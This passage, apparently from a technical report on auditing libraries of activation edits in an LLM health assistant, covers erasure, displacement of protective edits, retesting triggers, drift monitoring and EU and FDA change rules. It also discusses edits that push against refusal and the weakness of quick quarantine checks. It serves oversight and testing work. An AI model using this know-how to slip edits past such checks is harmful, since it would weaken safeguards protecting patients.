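Exact replay depends on keeping old libraries unchanged, which is awkward when they include users' own words. Jumle's memory system turns a remark in a conversation into an edit. If a user tells such a system that she is pregnant and later asks it to forget this, removing the edit from the current library isn't enough, because earlier versions still contain it. EU data-protection law gives people a right to erasure in many circumstances, and the exceptions in Articles 19 and 26 mean that the six-month minimum doesn't always justify refusing a request.

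A stored vector can reveal information about a user even though nobody can read its numbers directly. In Jumle's experiment, a stored remark about jazz made the model recommend jazz musicians, so someone with access to the model could learn about a user by applying her edits to neutral questions and reading the answers. If the operator can also link the edit to her account, it is safest to assume the edit is personal data.

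Storing users' edits apart from the shared library makes deletion much easier. The operator encrypts each user's edits with a separate key and destroys the key when that user asks for deletion. All copies, including those in old versions and backups, become unreadable at once. The log can still show that entry 4 of a deleted account contributed to an answer, but nobody can replay that answer exactly. An auditor should accept this loss and finish investigating serious incidents before the records expire, where the law allows the operator to keep them long enough.

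The shared matrix in Jumle's design makes this harder. An operator who saves a copy every day for six months has to rebuild about 180 old matrices after a single deletion. The assistant never used the rebuilt matrices for its original answers, so replays of the user's other conversations may differ from the originals. Storing each memory as a separate entry and adding the entries up only when a query arrives avoids both problems but takes more storage.

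The query text is often the most sensitive field, and removing names and other details from it also interferes with replay. Replacing "warfarin" with "a medicine" would change the retrieved edits and probably the answer. The operator can instead keep complete records for a short time under strict access controls, then delete the text and keep the edit numbers, similarities and gate decisions. These are enough to count how often each edit and each pair of edits occurs, though a rare edit for a particular illness can reveal a lot about the person whose query triggered it.

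The auditor can check deletion herself. From a test account, she stores a harmless but distinctive preference, asks a few questions that retrieve it, and then requests its deletion. The live assistant should stop using the preference, and a replay of the earlier answers should fail because the edit is missing. If the replay succeeds, the operator still has the data.

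## Deciding when a changed library needs a new evaluation

The test results so far hold only for one frozen manifest, but the operator of the health assistant will want to keep adding edits. Repeating every test after each addition would take far too many resources, and testing only the new edit would miss its effect on the rest of the library.

### How a new edit displaces old ones

Suppose patients complain that the assistant's answers about back pain are curt, and an engineer adds four edits about posture, exercise, heat and rest. The question about warfarin and ibuprofen also mentions a back, so the new edits' keys might have similarities to it between 0.83 and 0.86. The new edits would then take all four places and displace "Warn about drug interactions", which has a similarity of 0.82. The engineer didn't change that edit, and all four new ones may have passed their own tests.

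To estimate how often this happens, assume that every key is equally likely to be near a query. After one addition, 1,001 keys compete for four places, so the new edit enters the set for 4 / 1,001 = 0.4% of queries, or 4,000 a day at a million queries. After fifty additions, the probability that all four places still go to old edits is

(1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997) / (1,050 × 1,049 × 1,048 × 1,047) = 82.2%

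so the set changes for about 18% of queries.

Real keys cluster by subject. Each query still fills four places, so the usage shares of all 1,001 edits add up to 400% and average 0.4%, but a single edit's share can be far from that average. An edit about a rare drug may enter almost no sets, while one with a vague key, such as "Be kind about symptoms", might enter 10% of them. Fifty new edits on the same subject also compete mostly with one another. If they all concern infant sleep, and 1% of queries do too, they may change only about 1% of sets instead of 18%, but many of those sets will lose all four of their old edits.

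In some designs, an addition to the library can affect almost any query. DSEM mixes in a global vector computed from all its demonstrations, so one new demonstration slightly alters nearly every answer. RISER's router needs retraining before it can use a new vector, and retraining can change the strengths it assigns to the old vectors on any query.

### Rerunning the retriever on logged queries

The auditor can measure displacement without generating any answers. She runs the old and new libraries on a log of real queries and lists the queries whose composition changed. If the log includes each query's vector, checking an added edit takes one comparison per query, because the new edit enters the set exactly when its similarity exceeds that of the fourth edit recorded for that query. For a million queries and keys of 1,000 numbers, this takes a billion multiplications, fewer than an 8-billion-parameter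 model uses for one token.

She should then group the changed queries by the edit they lost. Suppose a new edit changes the set of edits chosen for 4,000 of a million logged queries, and 1,800 of those queries lose "Warn about drug interactions". If the assistant had used that edit 6,000 times in the log, the edit has lost 30% of its uses, even though 99.6% of queries are unaffected.

If the rest of the manifest is the same, queries with unchanged compositions get the same answers with the same probabilities as before, so the old test results still apply to them. This gives a limit for the new version:

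new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + δ × (failure rate on changed queries)

where δ is the share of queries whose composition changed. If the old version had 3,000 clean answers, its failure rate was at most 0.1%. The limit for the new version depends on how many randomly chosen changed queries the auditor tests:

| Change | δ | No new tests | 300 clean answers | 3,000 clean answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
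| One edit added | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.104% | 0.1004% |
| Fifty edits added | 17.8% | 17.9% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| New embedding model (invented δ) | 70% | 70.1% | 0.8% | 0.17% |

(The old and new limits each hold with 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90%.)

When only one edit is added, even a small test of the queries it affects brings the limit almost back to where it was. However, the query log must resemble future traffic. A log from July contains few questions about flu, and an edit added in autumn may displace other edits mainly on those questions.

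### What to test after an addition

The average failure rate can hide a bad edit, so the auditor also needs targeted tests:

- The new edit alone, on the five measures and at four strengths, takes 4,000 answers.
- The new edit's neighbours need testing with it. When one edit replaces another, the three that stay have already appeared together, so every new pair contains the new edit. If it appears alongside 90 others in the log, the auditor needs at least 30 sets, or 30,000 answers.
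- For 300 randomly chosen changed queries, she compares answers with the old and new sets, which takes 600 answers.
- Labelled questions show whether the retriever finds the edit when it should and leaves it out when it shouldn't.

This comes to about 35,000 answers, compared with ten million for the full tests of single edits and logged pairs.

The worst-case search takes more compute. Building bad sets greedily, with the new edit fixed as one of the four, takes about 21,000 trials, or 420,000 answers at 20 requests per trial. An operator who adds edits every week could run the search once a month on all the edits added that month, and immediately for any edit that points against refusal.

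### Deletions, encoders, strengths and base models

Deleting an edit affects only the queries that used it. For those queries, the best rejected edit takes its place, and the log already records which one that is. The replacement may never have been used with the other three edits, so the auditor has to test it with each of them. If the operator must withdraw a dangerous edit at once, she can keep its key and replace its vector with zeros. No other edit then takes its place, and the remaining three keep their strength under a plain average but become stronger under a rescaled one.

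Replacing the embedding model, or encoder, changes every key and query vector. The operator has to recompute all the keys, because similarities between old keys and new query vectors are meaningless, and set any gate thresholds again. The edits selected for most queries may change, but the stored edit vectors stay the same, so the tests of single edits remain valid.

When the retriever doesn't read edited activations, changing the strength, by contrast, leaves each query with the same four edits but changes the composition the model receives for every query. Even a reduction in strength needs testing, as the insecure-code vector showed.

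Almost nothing except the test questions carries over to a new base model. The operator has to make new vectors from that model's activations.

| Change | Queries affected | Results that still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Edit added or deleted | Those whose set changed | Tests of other edits, answers to unaffected queries |
| Edit rewritten under the same key | All that retrieve it | Retrieval tests, tests of other edits |
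| Gate threshold moved | Those scoring between the old and new thresholds | Tests of edits and sets, answers to other queries |
| New encoder | Possibly all | Tests of single edits and of sets applied by hand |
| New strength or composition rule | All that receive an edit | Retrieval tests, and single-edit tests at strengths already tried |
| New base model | All | None |

### Triggers for a full re-evaluation

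The auditor should compare each version of the library with the last one she fully evaluated, because small changes accumulate. If the operator adds one edit a day, each version differs from the previous day's on at most 0.4% of queries, assuming all keys are equally likely. After a year, however, 71% of queries receive a different set of edits than they did at the start.

She should also agree on the triggers with the operator in advance, so that nobody can adjust them to suit a release date. For the health assistant, any of these could require a full evaluation:

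- a new base model, number format, encoder, strength or composition rule
- a different set for more than 10% of logged queries since the last full evaluation, a limit that the 27th added edit would cross if keys were equally likely
- a loss of more than 5% of uses by any edit on a short list of protective ones
- a failure in selective testing that the operator can't trace to one edit and remove
- a failure rate in live answers above the limit from the last evaluation
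- twelve months without a full evaluation

The percentages are judgements, and an assistant that only adjusts tone could have looser ones. The operator can keep serving the old version until the new evaluation is complete.

Regulators have a similar problem when someone modifies a general-purpose model. The EU's Joint Research Centre discusses two ways to judge whether the result is a new model: comparing capabilities or individual answers directly, or using proxy measures of how the model was altered. The share of changed sets is also a proxy. It takes little compute to calculate, but it doesn't show whether any answers became worse.

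### Monitoring for compositions far from tested ones

Traffic can also change while the library stays the same. A new illness or a news story about a drcan prompt queries that receive combinations of edits no tested query received. The auditor needs to measure how far each live combination lies from the nearest tested one, because 82% of queries already receive an untested combination and an alarm for every one would be useless.

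The simplest measure of how close a live set is to a tested set is the number of edits they share. A live set that shares three edits with a tested set differs from it by one replacement. A set that shares at most one edit with every tested set is much more unusual. For designs with continuous weights, the software can instead measure the distance between the finished vectors. Comparing a vector of 4,096 numbers with 4,360 tested compositions takes about 18 million multiplications, which is negligible compared with the computation needed to generate the answer.

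Suppose 0.5% of live sets, or 5,000 a day, share at most one edit with any tested set. The auditor can grade 300 answers produced with these sets each week, and if none fails, the failure rate for this group was at most about 1% that week. For dangerous subjects such as doses, the software could send these queries to the unedited model. A set close to a tested one may still be unsafe, because the one edit that differs may interact badly with the others.

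The operator should also track each edit's share of traffic and the share of queries whose best similarity is low every week. A rise in the second share means patients are asking about subjects the library doesn't cover.

### Libraries that the system writes itself

An operator can hold back an engineer's edit until it passes testing, but this is harder when the system writes its own edits. With a memory like Jumle's, a user's next conversation may need an edit that the system wrote minutes earlier. If such a service wrote 300,000 edits a day, testing each one with 4,000 answers would take 1.2 billion answers a day.

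Under quarantine, the system stores each new edit but can't retrieve it until it passes automatic checks. These could cover the edit's length, its overlap with the refusal direction, how the model answers 20 harmful requests with the edit applied, and whether the edit changes replies the way the user wanted. The checks might take seconds, but they are weak. Even if the model complies with none of the 20 requests, its true rate of harmful compliance could be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. The checks also don't test the edit in combination with others.

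With delayed release, the operator collects new edits for a day or a week and then treats them like a batch from an engineer. In the meantime, the retriever can record which sets the new edits would have entered, without applying them. Because of the delay, a user who mentions an allergy on Monday may not benefit until the following week. Such facts probably belong in the prompt anyway, where they can take effect at once and an auditor can read them.

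The strictest option is to serve a frozen version of the library while the system writes to a separate copy, which replaces the frozen one after an evaluation. This suits Neural Procedural Memory, whose pool gained little task-specific content beyond a moderate size, so going without a month of new experience may do little harm.

If none of these is acceptable, the operator can at least limit the effect of a new edit. It can keep each user's edits private, so that they don't displace other edits in other people's answers. It can also reserve one of the four places for self-written edits, which leaves the other three for the tested library.

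Random sampling gives only a loose limit at this scale. If the auditor tests 300 recent edits and finds none harmful, up to about 1% of the edits written in that period could still be harmful, or 3,000 a day. This estimate can go out of date quickly in a system that learns from its own behaviour. The edits influence the agent's actions, which become the material for the next edits, so a bad edit can help produce more like it.

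### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

Legislators have already written rules for products that change after approval. Point 23 of the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a "substantial modification" as a change that a provider makes to an AI system after its release and that meets two conditions. The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, and the change affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

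Paragraph 4 of *Article 43* (European Commission) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The European Union's July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, left both provisions unchanged.

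The European Commission's *Recital 128* page explains "learning" as automatic adaptation, so an edit that an engineer adds by hand probably falls outside the exception for learning systems. But the definition excludes planned changes, so the operator can still exempt such additions by planning them in the initial assessment. The recital also refers to changes that "may affect" compliance, while the definition requires an actual effect. An operator who hasn't checked for displacement can't tell whether a new edit affects compliance.

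CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a research centre on regulation, describes a case much like displacement. A hospital uses four AI systems, one of which rates patients' risk before surgery. The maker recalibrates that system under a plan declared in advance, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. But a second system uses the ratings to set its alarm thresholds on the ward, and it may now perform worse although nobody changed it.

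The paper also supports selective retesting. It cites the Commission's "Blue Guide" to product rules, under which manufacturers don't have to repeat tests on unaffected aspects of a product, even after a substantial modification. CERRE suggests that the EU's AI Office consider checking periodically whether small updates have together become substantial, to prevent them from undermining the rule. These checks would work much like the auditor's 10% trigger. The AI Office was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026.

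If a system is already in use when the high-risk rules begin to apply, the amended Article 111 subjects it to those rules only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for providers' plans for monitoring their systems after release.

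### Change control plans and the US commitments

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise future changes to a medical device as part of the original marketing application, through a predetermined change control plan, so the manufacturer doesn't have to submit a new application for them (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device*, 2024). According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan should describe the intended modifications and the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and assess their impact. The FDA first issued the final guidance in December 2024, and the version on its website, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, dates from August 2025.

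If the FDA regulated the health assistant as a device, the assistant's plan might permit up to 20 new edits a month on subjects the library already covers. The plan could require the tests described above for each edit and forbid any release that takes more than 5% of uses away from a protective edit. It is unknown whether the FDA would accept such a plan.

Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have promised the White House they will hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The dated commitments listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) don't define a changed system or specify when a change requires another audit. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies also promised to set minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027, and those standards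 might address changes.

No regulator is known to have ruled on an edit library, so every entry below is an interpretation. The table assumes that the assistant counts as high-risk in the EU and as a device in the US:

| Rule | One added edit | Library rebuilt with a new encoder |
|---|---|---|
| EU: substantial modification | Probably not, if the first assessment planned for it or tests show that compliance is unaffected | Probably, unless the first assessment planned for the rebuild |
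| EU: exception for learning systems | Possible if the system wrote the edit within limits set in advance | Unlikely, because engineers chose the new encoder |
| EU: significant design change in an older system | Almost certainly not | Arguable |
| FDA: change control plan | Covered if the plan describes such additions and the edit passes the plan's tests | Probably needs a new submission, unless the plan describes the rebuild and how to validate it |
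| US commitments on auditors | No stated requirement for a new audit | No stated requirement for a new audit |
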